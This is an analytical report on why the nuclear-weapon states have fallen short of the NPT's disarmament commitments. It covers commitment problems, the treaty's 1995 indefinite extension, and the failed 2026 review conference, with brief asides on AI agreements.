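Few of these items came with a date. The 2000 conference called for the treaty on bomb material within five years, and the five states missed that target. The 2010 conference asked them to report on their progress by 2014, which they did. A government can always say it is still working on most of the rest. In *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026), a collection from Pugwash, an international network of scientists, Cesar Jaramillo calls the 2010 plan "less a roadmap than a relic", which diplomats invoke but rarely use to assess anyone's performance. Jaramillo argues that without clear measures, nobody can tell whether states are acting in good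 faith or just repeating themselves.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has not taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear technology, and nine of those ratifications are missing. Three of the nine countries are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. China and the United States signed but never ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Britain and France, the other two nuclear-weapon states, have ratified it. The treaty also needs ratification by Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

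The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT have not tested a nuclear weapon for 30 years, and a worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions. This is probably the best-kept of the disarmament promises. However, the halt is voluntary, and Kimball warns that Trump has threatened to resume testing.

The other missing treaty would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva, agreed in 1995 to negotiate it, but the conference works by consensus and has never produced a text. In recent years the main obstacle has been Pakistan, which objects that banning only new production would lock in India's larger stockpile. The United States, Russia, Britain and France say they have stopped producing such material for weapons, but China has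 made no such declaration.

The five can therefore fairly blame others for part of the failure on both treaties, but not for the commitments that each could have kept alone. No foreign government prevented the US Senate from approving the test ban, or made the United States leave the treaty on missile defences two years after promising to preserve it. Britain stopped publishing the size of its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same, although both could have kept publishing without a negotiating partner.

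### The build-up since 2020

China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. It had roughly 250 warheads in 2013 and about 620 in January 2026, with most of the growth since 2020. The US Defense Department believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new fields of underground silos, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. They think China still stores the vast majority of its warheads separately from its missiles. The Defense Department expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would be about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile.

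Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to about 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 the government raised the upper limit from 225 to 260. It does not seem to have built the extra warheads yet. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in the French arsenal, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). He gave no number that outsiders can check, since France will no longer disclose its total. France also plans to equip an airbase in the east of the country for two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035.

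The American and Russian programmes have so far replaced more weapons than they have added. The United States is developing a new land-based missile, submarine and bomber, along with new or modified warheads. Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era long-range forces. Both programmes are late, and the new American missile, Sentinel, is expected to cost about 81% more than first projected. American officials predicted in 2020 that Russia would greatly increase its short-range warheads, but this has not happened.

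Replacing an old missile does not by itself breach Article VI, and any state with nuclear weapons has to keep them safe and working. But these purchases are for the long term. Because Sentinel is delayed, the Minuteman III missile it is meant to replace will stay in service until at least 2050, eighty years after the NPT entered into force. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the nuclear-armed states plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely, and that this conflicts with the treaty's objective and spirit.

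### Explanations for the record

The nuclear-weapon states defend their record first by pointing to the size of the cuts. Arsenals have shrunk by 83% from the peak, and two rivals made most of that reduction in a little over two decades. The states also argue that further progress depends on security. In the 2022 statement, all five said they wanted to create an environment "more conducive to progress on disarmament". Since then, Russia has invaded Ukraine and European governments have begun to doubt American protection.

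Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can also blame others for the lack of disarmament. At the 2026 review conference, the American delegation focused on China's build-up, while China and Russia blamed the United States for letting New START lapse. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China's stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one, which gives it a reasonable case for not cutting first but does little to justify more than doubling its stockpile.

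The security argument has some force, since governments find it harder to give up weapons when they feel threatened. But it lets the nuclear-weapon states decide when conditions are good enough, and several of them have helped make conditions worse. It also doesn't explain why, in the decade after the Cold War, when there was no serious prospect of war between the United States and Russia, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and START II failed to take effect.

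Critics reply that the cuts owed little to the NPT and came when the Cold War ended, leaving two governments with far more warheads than they could use. The American figures fit this account well. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*, the vast majority of the reduction came under George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, and cuts since 2008 have been slow and limited. The official stockpile fell by only 4% between 1994 and 2001, a period that includes both the treaty's indefinite extension and the thirteen steps. George W. Bush then cut it deeply while abandoning the missile-defence treaty, despite the promise in the thirteen steps to preserve it.

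This timing cannot prove that the NPT had no influence. Without it there might have been more nuclear-armed states, and the United States and Russia might then have kept more weapons. Cuts made out of self-interest still count under Article VI, which sets no condition on motive, but they are less useful as a guide to what a government will do once its interests change. France chose to cut its stockpile from about 540 warheads in 1992 to about 300 in 2013, which no treaty required, and no treaty prevented it from deciding in 2026 to enlarge the stockpile again.

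## Why a promise to disarm later was weak

When France decided in 2026 to enlarge its arsenal again, it followed its interests at the time. Economists and political scientists have long studied why even sincere promises about future conduct tend to fail this way.

### Promises that lose their point

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government that chooses the best policy afresh at each moment can do worse than one that binds itself in advance, because people act today on what they expect it to do tomorrow. Suppose a government does not want houses built on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. Builders would stay away if they believed this. But they can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up dams and levees.

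Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best at the outset stops being best once the other side has acted on it. In the two-period version of the model, a later policy affects welfare both directly and through what people did earlier because they expected it. A government that decides only when the second period arrives takes the earlier behaviour as given, so it ignores the policy's effect through expectations. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a government that weighs the whole future correctly may have no reason to honour expectations once people have acted on them.

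Their other everyday example, patents, is closer to the NPT. A government offers inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, so a government free to choose again would cancel the monopoly. Similarly, the nuclear-weapon states offered disarmament partly to get other states to renounce nuclear weapons, and once those states had done so, disarming would not secure any further renunciation. The parallel is imperfect because an inventor invents once, whereas a non-nuclear-weapon state must keep abstaining and could in principle stop.

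Inventors can rely on patents because courts will enforce them, but there is usually no court to enforce deals between states. Fearon (1995) starts from this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* and asks why states sometimes fight even though some deal would leave both better off. Part of his answer is that one side may have good reason to break the deal later, and nobody can stop it.

His model includes a state that is growing stronger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that its chance of winning a war against its neighbour is 50% today and will be 80% next year. It can then demand about 80% of whatever the two are disputing, plus a little more because the neighbour wants to avoid the cost of fighting. It can promise now to keep asking for only half, but nothing will hold it to that promise next year. If the neighbour expects to lose enough by waiting, it does better to attack now.

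The mistrust arises because the situation gives one state a reason to renege, even if neither state is greedy or misreads the other. Fearon suggests that before 1914 Russia might have liked to assure Austria-Hungary that it would not exploit its growing strength in the Balkans, but that such a deal was not worth proposing because it was so plainly unenforceable.

Fearon was explaining wars, and Powell (2006) warns that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label if it means only that states cannot bind themselves. But the NPT resembles Fearon's cases in a more specific way, because carrying out the deal shifts bargaining power. Before it joined, a country with a weapons programme, such as Sweden, could demand something in return for its consent. Once it had joined, given up the programme and admitted inspectors, it had much less to withhold.

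### A rule for deferred promises

These arguments suggest that an incumbent keeps a deferred promise only if it would lose less by keeping the promise than it could expect to lose by breaking it. The expected loss from breaking it is the penalty multiplied by the chance that anyone imposes the penalty.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would lose 10 by disarming and 12 if it were penalized for breaking its promise to disarm, in whatever units it uses to weigh security, money and domestic politics. If the penalty is certain, the government disarms. If the chance of a penalty is only 20%, the expected penalty is 12 × 0.2 = 2.4, and the government keeps its weapons. At that chance, the penalty would have to exceed 50 for disarming to be the better choice. With a penalty of 12, the chance would have to exceed 83%.

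The cost of disarming is what a government loses by keeping its word minus what it gains, such as the money it saves on weapons. The penalty for breaking its word includes a damaged reputation as well as any deliberate punishment by other states. When the gains from disarming exceed the losses, a government will disarm without pressure, as the United States and Russia did with surplus weapons after the Cold War.

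The rule ignores governments that keep promises on principle. But a state that gives something up for a promise, whether about warheads or AI, cannot choose its partner's future leaders, who may not keep promises on principle.

### The threat to leave

Article VI contains no penalty for failing to disarm, so the non-nuclear-weapon states have to impose one themselves. The heaviest they could impose is to leave the treaty and regain the freedom to build nuclear weapons. If dozens of countries did so, the nuclear-weapon states would lose what they gained in 1968. In terms of the rule, this penalty is very large but very unlikely to be imposed, because leaving would also hurt most of the countries that left.

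The non-nuclear-weapon states made their promises to one another as well as to the five nuclear-weapon states. Gibbons cites a 1962 United Nations inquiry into why countries without nuclear weapons might accept a treaty against their spread. The inquiry suggested that reciprocity was a driving force. She thinks the treaty's most important benefit is the knowledge that neighbours and likely adversaries will not acquire the weapons. If Argentina left the treaty to punish Washington for its new missiles, Brazil would have the most reason to worry.

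Kaplow (2014) adds that where a bargain depends heavily on reciprocity, states pay more attention to the regime's track record when deciding whether to comply. On that reasoning, members have a reason to stay because few of them have built nuclear weapons, even if the five nuclear-weapon states have disarmed little.

Gibbons describes a milder form of protest, in which states would withdraw from the NPT but remain in regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons outright for its parties. Their neighbours would then have little to fear. In 2021 she thought such mass withdrawals unlikely, partly because the TPNW's supporters constantly had to deny that it undermined the NPT. A threat to leave in this way is more believable than a threat to build bombs because carrying it out would harm the leavers less. But it would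 also harm the nuclear-weapon states less, since the leavers would still be without nuclear weapons. It would mainly damage the treaty's standing, and perhaps the next attempt to hold a more dangerous country to it.

North Korea, the only state to have left the treaty, wanted its own nuclear weapons and was not trying to enforce Article VI. According to Gibbons, it obtained "peaceful" technology inside the treaty, then left and used that technology in a weapons programme. It tested its first bomb in 2006. South Korea and Japan stayed in the treaty under American protection. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea, but the nuclear-weapon states did not respond by disarming faster. Gibbons concludes that the great powers should impose greater consequences for abusing the withdrawal clause.

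A threat to leave the treaty is therefore most believable from a government that wants nuclear weapons, and disarmament by the five recognised nuclear powers might not change that government's mind. By 2021 leaders in Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had all hinted at leaving or at building weapons. In 2019 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan complained, in terms many non-aligned diplomats would recognise, that countries with nuclear missiles were telling Turkey it could not have them. But the Saudi crown prince had said in 2018 that his country would match an Iranian bomb, and cuts to the American or Russian arsenal would not remove his worry about Iran.

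### The decision of 1995

For its first 25 years, the treaty gave the non-nuclear-weapon states some leverage without their having to withdraw, because its first term ended in 1995. A majority at that year's extension conference could renew the treaty for one or more fixed periods, so that its future depended on a later decision, though the conference could not end it immediately.

The nuclear-weapon states made concessions as the conference approached. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, these included Washington dropping a proposal to give countries an easy way out of the test-ban treaty after ten years, and announcements that more nuclear weapons would leave service. Each of the five also declared under what conditions it would refrain from using nuclear weapons against states that had none. The Security Council took note of those declarations on 11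 April 1995, six days before the conference opened.

Non-aligned states had meanwhile prepared an alternative to permanence. In September 1994 they suggested renewing the treaty for 25 years, with or without a vote of the parties, according to Jean du Preez in the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*. In January 1995 South Africa, which was assigned to analyse the legal options, identified another one, a series of successive fixed periods. Malaysia's delegate said that rolling 25-year periods would in effect make the treaty permanent while keeping a legal basis for the parties to judge the nuclear-weapon states' compliance with Article VI, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). The next decision would have been due in 2020.

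Too few states supported this idea for it to pass. By 11 May, when the conference made its decision, 14 states had sponsored the draft Indonesia introduced for extension by fixed periods, and 111 had sponsored Canada's draft for indefinite extension. Mexico had submitted its own text. The treaty had 178 parties at the time, so 90 votes would have been enough to decide the extension. Opponents could not block an indefinite extension, but they could force a vote that showed how many states disliked it. China had pressed strongly for consensus, and France, speaking for the European Union, was pleased to have secured more than "a simple majority".

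Some delegates doubted that the majority had backed indefinite extension freely. All the nuclear-weapon states except China had made unconditional, indefinite extension a major aim of foreign policy, and they put what the Acronym Institute describes as enormous political, economic and diplomatic effort into it. Malaysia believed that a secret ballot would have produced the opposite result. *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of American policy in the early 1990s, attributes the outcome to the dominance of the United States after the Cold War, which allowed it to entrench a regime that many governments considered unjust. Pressure may explain why many of the 111 sponsors signed on, but it explains the European sponsors less well, because the European Union had made extension a priority of its own.

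Indonesia and South Africa suggested the trade that avoided a vote. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, they proposed tying indefinite extension to a stronger review process and a set of agreed principles. On 11 May the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, put three decisions to the delegates as a package. Nobody objected, and Rauf and Johnson's *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* counts 174 states as approving it.

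NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995) shows what the non-nuclear-weapon states obtained. The parties would hold preparatory meetings, normally of ten working days, in each of the three years before a review conference, and the conferences would look forward as well as back. The parties also adopted twenty principles and objectives. On disarmament, these called for:

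- a test-ban treaty by 1996, with "utmost restraint" by the nuclear-weapon states until it took effect;
- immediate negotiations, and their early conclusion, on a ban on producing bomb material;
- "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal.

Another principle raised the possibility of a binding treaty to protect non-nuclear-weapon states against nuclear attack. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored a separate resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Arab governments cared about this because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Malaysia and like-minded states had wanted specific disarmament measures with dates. Malaysia's delegate said that the nuclear-weapon states, "seemingly confident of numbers", had turned them down.

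China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May, four days after the extension, and another on 17 August, as the Acronym Institute records. France began its own series of tests in September. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty, the only disarmament measure in the package with a deadline, in 1996. By then China and France had carried out their last tests, so a ban restricted them less than it would have a year earlier. The treaty is still not in force, and talks on bomb material have never produced a text. No binding treaty prohibits nuclear attack on non-nuclear-weapon states, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. African and South-East Asian states did sign treaties creating such zones within a year, as the principles had encouraged, but that was mostly the work of countries without nuclear weapons.

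The legal form of the package let the nuclear-weapon states default on disarmament with little penalty. The extension decision provides that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" because a majority wanted this, and it mentions the disarmament principles only in its preamble. Iran's delegate called the extension "conditional", but the parties agreed on no procedure for reopening the treaty's duration if the nuclear-weapon states ignored the conditions. The Acronym Institute calls the result a "politically binding package", which in practice means that the penalty for default is criticism. On the day of the decision, Ibrahim Gambari of Nigeria warned that an indefinite extension without a timetable for disarmament would remove the urge to negotiate quickly.

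France, again speaking for the European Union, argued on the contrary that permanence would increase confidence between states, and that disarmament could not progress further without that confidence. The argument is reasonable in principle, since a government that no longer fears new nuclear rivals should find it less risky to disarm, but later events have not supported it. Du Preez writes that the divisions in 2026 are at least as wide as they were in 1995, "when solemn promises were made" to secure the extension.

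Renewing the treaty for fixed periods, which Finke also considers for AI agreements, would have kept a regular occasion for bargaining, but it might not have given the critics much more power. Malaysia and Nigeria, two of the harshest critics on 11 May, reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty in the same speeches. If the nuclear-weapon states knew that nearly everyone would renew in the end, they could expect to secure each renewal with a few concessions, probably made in the months beforehand, as in 1995.

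### Other explanations

Rivalry among the five could explain the lack of disarmament by itself, without weak threats. None of them wants to disarm first. In 2020 the Trump administration demanded that China join the talks as a condition of extending New START, although China had an estimated 300 warheads and the United States and Russia had more than 4,000 each. Gibbons notes that Beijing would not accept this. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns of a three-way arms race.

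In this account, each nuclear-weapon state has Fearon's problem with the others, because a government that scrapped its last warhead could not hold its rival to a promise to follow. Rivalry makes disarming more dangerous, possibly enough to outweigh any penalty the non-nuclear-weapon states could impose for keeping weapons. If so, a better-drafted Article VI would also have failed. The argument is persuasive about the final steps to zero, but much less so about the test ban, which the US Senate rejected in 1999 although the United States had already carried out more nuclear tests than any other country.

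Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, see the treaty as the joint work of two superpowers. Their game-theoretic model combines two earlier accounts of the treaty, as a grand bargain that states joined willingly and as a cartel that the strong imposed on the weak. In the model, most states comply voluntarily because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few want the bomb regardless, and only the superpowers can stop them. Neither superpower will do this alone, since it would carry the whole burden while the other took advantage. If they collude, they can manage to police these few states, but only because the rest comply without policing. Coe and Vaynman find support for these predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or to comply with it.

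In the late 1970s, for example, the two superpowers colluded to stop a South African nuclear test. The Soviet Union detected preparations for it in the desert and alerted the United States, which pressed South Africa to call it off. Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that Washington coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programmes, and say it also pushed reluctant states to sign the NPT.

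The model's account of how the collusion began is more open to dispute. Coe and Vaynman trace it to the trouble caused by newly nuclear allies, with France challenging NATO from within and China quarrelling with Moscow. The historian Leopoldo Nuti is unconvinced in his review for *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thinks Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany mattered more, as did the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States, which gave both powers a reason to stabilise Europe. Macdonald, another of the reviewers, finds the model persuasive for a world of two superpowers but asks whether China would be as willing to collude.

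Whichever history is right, the states that enforced the treaty had also promised to disarm. They had the means and the motive to punish a small country that broke its promise, but no one could do the same to them. Collusion therefore supports the weak-threats explanation more than it competes with it.

A bigger problem for critics of the five is that other states may not have joined the treaty in exchange for disarmament. Many had other good reasons to join. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a think tank in Washington, points out that each superpower protected many non-nuclear countries, which could do without the bomb as long as they trusted their protector. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls these arrangements transactional, because protection depended on giving up nuclear ambitions. It gives such guarantees and export controls much of the credit for the small number of nuclear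 powers. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations likewise argues that countries keep to the regime because they feel safer with it than without it.

Other accounts treat disarmament as central to the treaty. Dean Rust, who worked on non-proliferation at the US arms control agency from 1976 to 1997, told ADST, an American oral history project, that non-nuclear states gave up the right to acquire weapons in return for a promise that the nuclear states would get rid of theirs. A 2017 paper from the Carnegie Endowment argues that nearly 200 states will stay motivated over time only if the few with nuclear weapons show they are willing to eliminate them.

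The treaty's membership record suggests that security was the main reason states joined and stayed. Over 56 years in which disarmament disappointed most of the members, only North Korea has left, and it left to get the bomb. If disarmament had been the main thing members wanted in return, more of them should have left or at least seriously threatened to. But disarmament was still part of what they wanted, because governments insisted on Article VI in 1968 and on the principles in 1995, when they could have had the treaty without either. The five nuclear-weapon states could withhold disarmament with little consequence because it was not what kept most members in.

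## Review conferences and their failures

Since the treaty became permanent in 1995, criticism has been the main penalty that non-nuclear-weapon states can impose when disarmament stalls. They voice it most formally at review conferences, but the nuclear-weapon states also take part, and any one of them can block agreement on a verdict.

### How a review works

Preparatory meetings in the three years before a conference are supposed to settle its procedure and recommend what it should decide. In the latest cycle they settled only the procedure. The chair of the 2024 meeting consulted each regional group and redrafted a factual summary of the discussion, according to a United Nations record. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a newsletter from a women's peace organisation, reports that the parties agreed only to list the summary among the working papers, and that Russia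 insisted on a footnote saying it was not a consensus text. The 2025 meeting set the conference's dates and elected its president. It made no recommendations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2026).

The conference lasts four weeks. After the opening speeches, three main committees divide the work. One deals with disarmament, another with safeguards and regional questions, and the third with peaceful nuclear energy. Each is supposed to send agreed passages to the president, who combines them into a draft outcome document. In 2026 all three sent reports that covered only procedure and left the substance to the president, as Elbahtimy writes in *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). The smaller body that considered Article VI met only twice, according to the United Nations' *(15th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties*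 (2026), an automatic transcript.

The conference adopts its decisions by consensus. The president asks whether delegates wish to adopt a text, and it passes if nobody objects. The transcript of the final morning, the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), shows the president using this procedure to set the next conference for 2031, after noting that a Dutch proposal to hold it in 2030 lacked consensus.

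The rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once efforts at consensus have run out, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way. A majority could probably pass stronger language on disarmament, though the five nuclear-weapon states, which would have to carry it out, could then say they had never agreed to it. So in practice each of the roughly 190 parties has a veto. Delegations seldom have to use it in public, because a president who wants agreement will usually drop a passage that one of them firmly rejects.

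### The record since 1975

Only four of the eleven conferences have agreed on a full final document.

| Year | Outcome | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration | Non-aligned demands for a test ban and deep cuts |
| 1980 | No final declaration | Lack of disarmament, especially a test ban |
| 1985 | Final declaration | Test ban; the text recorded both positions |
| 1990 | No final declaration | Test ban |
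| 1995 | Treaty extended indefinitely, but no agreed review of its record | How to judge progress on disarmament |
| 2000 | Final document with thirteen steps | Disarmament commitments; Iraq's compliance |
| 2005 | No agreement on substance | Status of the 2000 commitments; Iran; the Middle East |
| 2010 | Action plan with 64 actions | Deadlines for disarmament; a Middle East zone |
| 2015 | No agreement on substance | A conference on a Middle East zone |
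| 2022 | No agreement on substance | The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine |
| 2026 | No agreement on substance | Iran's nuclear programme |

The review process has now failed three times in a row, for the first time. *Is the NPT too big to fail?* (Gaillot, 2026) highlights the successes of 1995, 2000 and 2010. All three came within a 15-year period when the United States and Russia were still signing arms treaties.

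Disputes over disarmament directly caused some of the earlier failures. In 1980 and 1990, non-aligned states wanted a commitment to a test ban that at least some nuclear-weapon states would not give. In 2005, the United States was unwilling to reaffirm the disarmament commitments it had accepted in 2000. The last three conferences failed over regional disputes, so their failures are harder to link to disarmament.

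### The shrinking draft of 2026

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN and president of the 2026 conference, tried to avoid another failure by producing a shorter draft earlier. He circulated the first version, which had 107 paragraphs on 13 pages, on 6 May, in the second week. In 2022 delegates did not see a comparable draft until the last week. It had 289 paragraphs, and they never adopted it.

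Five drafts followed, according to the document numbers. The first was the text of 6 May, and the conference secretariat then issued revisions numbered 1 to 4. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) also calls the last draft the fifth. Viet said at the close that he had put forward four versions, probably counting only the revisions, and *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) also counts four. Some observers label the last text "CRP.4", but the UN lists it as Revision 4.

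The first revision, on 13 May, lengthened the draft to 14 pages before later revisions shortened it. It was in some ways tougher on the five nuclear-weapon states. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, Viet's team added the words "urgently" and "at an early date" in several places and referred to "the lack of progress on good faith negotiations". France and Russia objected that such additions "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context".

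The second revision came out on Sunday 17 May and was slightly longer again. On Monday delegates began commenting on it in order, and after two full sessions they had not finished the preamble. Elbahtimy explains that agreement depends on trades, since each government cares intensely about a few subjects and would give way on others, and that commenting in order prevents those trades. On Tuesday Viet moved the talks behind closed doors.

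The text that came out on the night of 20 May had 45 numbered paragraphs, down from 93, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026). The final revision, which was eight pages long, followed a day later. The table compares its main disarmament passages with earlier wording.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control talks | The United States and Russia should start negotiating a successor to New START (first draft) | The five should hold "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions" |
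| Commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | The conference reaffirms that all remain valid (first draft) | The conference recalls them |
| Permanent possession | Extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply possessing the weapons indefinitely (first draft) | Removed |
| First use | The five should adopt policies of not using nuclear weapons first (Revision 1) | Removed |
| Humanitarian harm | Consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons (first draft) | Consequences of "nuclear war" |
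| Reducing risk | The five should "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war" (Revision 2) | Voluntary measures |
| Questioning the five | A session on each state's report at every review conference, with questions sent in advance (Revision 3) | Discussion in a "private plenary", in the next review cycle only |

The United Nations adds that criticism of states for modernising and enlarging their arsenals also disappeared, along with calls to stop producing bomb material and the stronger wording on legally binding promises not to attack non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear weapons.

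Kimball writes that the five nuclear-weapon states methodically forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to hold urgent discussions. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the same account. Most of the cutting took place in closed talks, so outsiders rely on diplomats and observers to learn who demanded what. The earlier open sessions provide firmer evidence, and there the five often wanted different things. Russia preferred "ultimate and complete elimination" of nuclear weapons to "total elimination". It also objected to a passage on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, though the passage had unusually broad support. The United States considered the two-country framework for arms control outdated. China disliked a call to bring all five into future agreements but favoured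 a pledge against first use, which the United States and Russia opposed.

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states could veto the draft, so it could keep only what none of them firmly opposed. Negotiators removed text that China objected to and text that the United States objected to, and the non-nuclear-weapon states lost both times.

The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) compares the final paragraph on dialogue with Article VI and criticizes the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing language already in the treaty. The comparison is fair for the word "negotiations" but weaker on urgency, because Article VI applies "at an early date" only to the arms race. The final draft mentioned Article VI obligations elsewhere, so it did not deny the duty to negotiate, but it avoided calling on the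 five states to start.

The New Agenda Coalition also objected to a change in how the text described risk reduction. Early drafts presented it as a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons, but the final draft used the phrase "strategic risk reduction". According to Sethi and Samudra, the coalition thought this too speculative and complained that it let the nuclear-weapon states attach further conditions to disarmament whenever they chose. In the coalition's view, the five states could now put off disarming until they themselves decided there was stability. After the conference, Ireland said in a published statement for the group that many non-nuclear-weapon states had shown considerable flexibility in the negotiations and that the group had expected more from the nuclear-weapon states.

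### What survived on the test ban

The test ban is the clearest case of the majority getting its way against a nuclear-weapon state. The first draft had four paragraphs on nuclear testing. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that the United States called parts of them "problematic" and, on 8 May, asked for language on detecting small explosions instead of a focus on bringing the test-ban treaty into force. Dozens of governments objected. The final draft still stressed that the nuclear-weapon states need to ratify the treaty and keep their moratoriums on "all nuclear test explosions", and it praised the worldwide network of sensors.

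The final draft no longer mentioned very small explosions or subcritical tests, which involve nuclear material but no self-sustaining chain reaction. It also dropped a line on strengthening the "norm" against testing, a word Russia had called too abstract. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, treats the deletion of that line as permission to resume testing. This goes too far, because the same draft asked the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their testing moratoriums.

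The majority could hold out on the test ban treaty partly because the United States was the only nuclear-weapon state resisting the treaty itself. China restated its support during the conference, although it has never ratified the treaty. France, which has ratified it, persuaded the United States and Britain to join it in endorsing talks on better monitoring. The other states had no similar split among the five nuclear-weapon states to help them on disarmament negotiations.

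### Why the president put no text to the conference

By the last day, only paragraph 15 was still in brackets, which usually mean that delegates have not agreed on the wording. It expressed serious concern about states that had not complied with their safeguards agreements, and ended by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

The United States and Iran had disagreed over the text on Iran since the first draft, which criticised Iran's failure to comply with inspections and noted "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States and Israel had bombed those facilities in 2025 and 2026. The United States objected to the passage on the attacks, and Viet removed it in the first revision. Iran objected to being singled out by name. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the US delegation insisted on keeping the criticism of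 Iran, while Iran refused to accept it and complained that the condemnation of the attacks had been removed.

Viet could have put the draft forward anyway. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) describes this as one of a president's strongest levers, because it forces an objector to block the text openly. It notes that either the United States or Iran would have had to object, depending on how Viet worded the paragraph. Viet decided against it. He told reporters that he wanted to stay neutral and that, because he had seen there was no consensus, no state had blocked it.

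The US delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the final revision and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. He then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process, including the questioning of the five nuclear-weapon states about their reports, as a separate decision. Japan supported him. China and Russia opposed the proposal, with China arguing that the draft was a package, and it failed. Chatham House says Iran blocked it too. The conference therefore did not adopt even the modest scrutiny of the nuclear-weapon states that remained in the draft.

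### Whether unmet disarmament was the cause

The states that blocked agreement at the last three conferences did so for reasons other than the lack of disarmament. In 2015 Arab governments wanted a conference on ridding the Middle East of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and the United States rejected a plan that could go ahead without Israel's consent. In 2022 Russia alone rejected the text, because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian troops had occupied. In 2026 the United States and Iran were deadlocked. Iran objected to how the text dealt with Iran, although its delegate also accused the Western nuclear powers of violating their disarmament obligations.

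The 2015 dispute concerned an old promise, though a different one from Article VI. Arab governments had accepted the treaty's indefinite extension partly in return for the 1995 resolution on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Rauf writes that none of the resolution's requirements has been met. They were still waiting for the zone, much as the non-nuclear-weapon states were still waiting for disarmament.

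Some also blame unmet disarmament for the failures of the 2022 and 2026 conferences, but their argument is less direct. They say that governments that see the bargain as one-sided have little reason to work or make concessions to save a final document. Cudey writes in a commentary for BASIC that the perceived imbalance between the two halves of the bargain erodes the treaty more than any single crisis does. Ireland (2026) told the conference that the promise of Article VI was unfulfilled and "in retreat".

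By Elbahtimy's account, the draft was so diluted by the last day that many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to whether it passed. Putting a text to the conference embarrasses an objector only if most of the other governments want it. Had the draft contained real disarmament commitments, dozens of governments might have pressed Washington and Tehran to agree on a wording, and Viet might have dared to put it to the conference.

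This explanation is plausible for 2026, when the two sides were arguing over one paragraph, though Viet gave neutrality as his reason and did not mention weak support. It does not explain 2022 well. Russia objected openly and took the criticism, and greater goodwill among non-nuclear-weapon states probably would not have made Moscow accept language about a power station it was holding by force.

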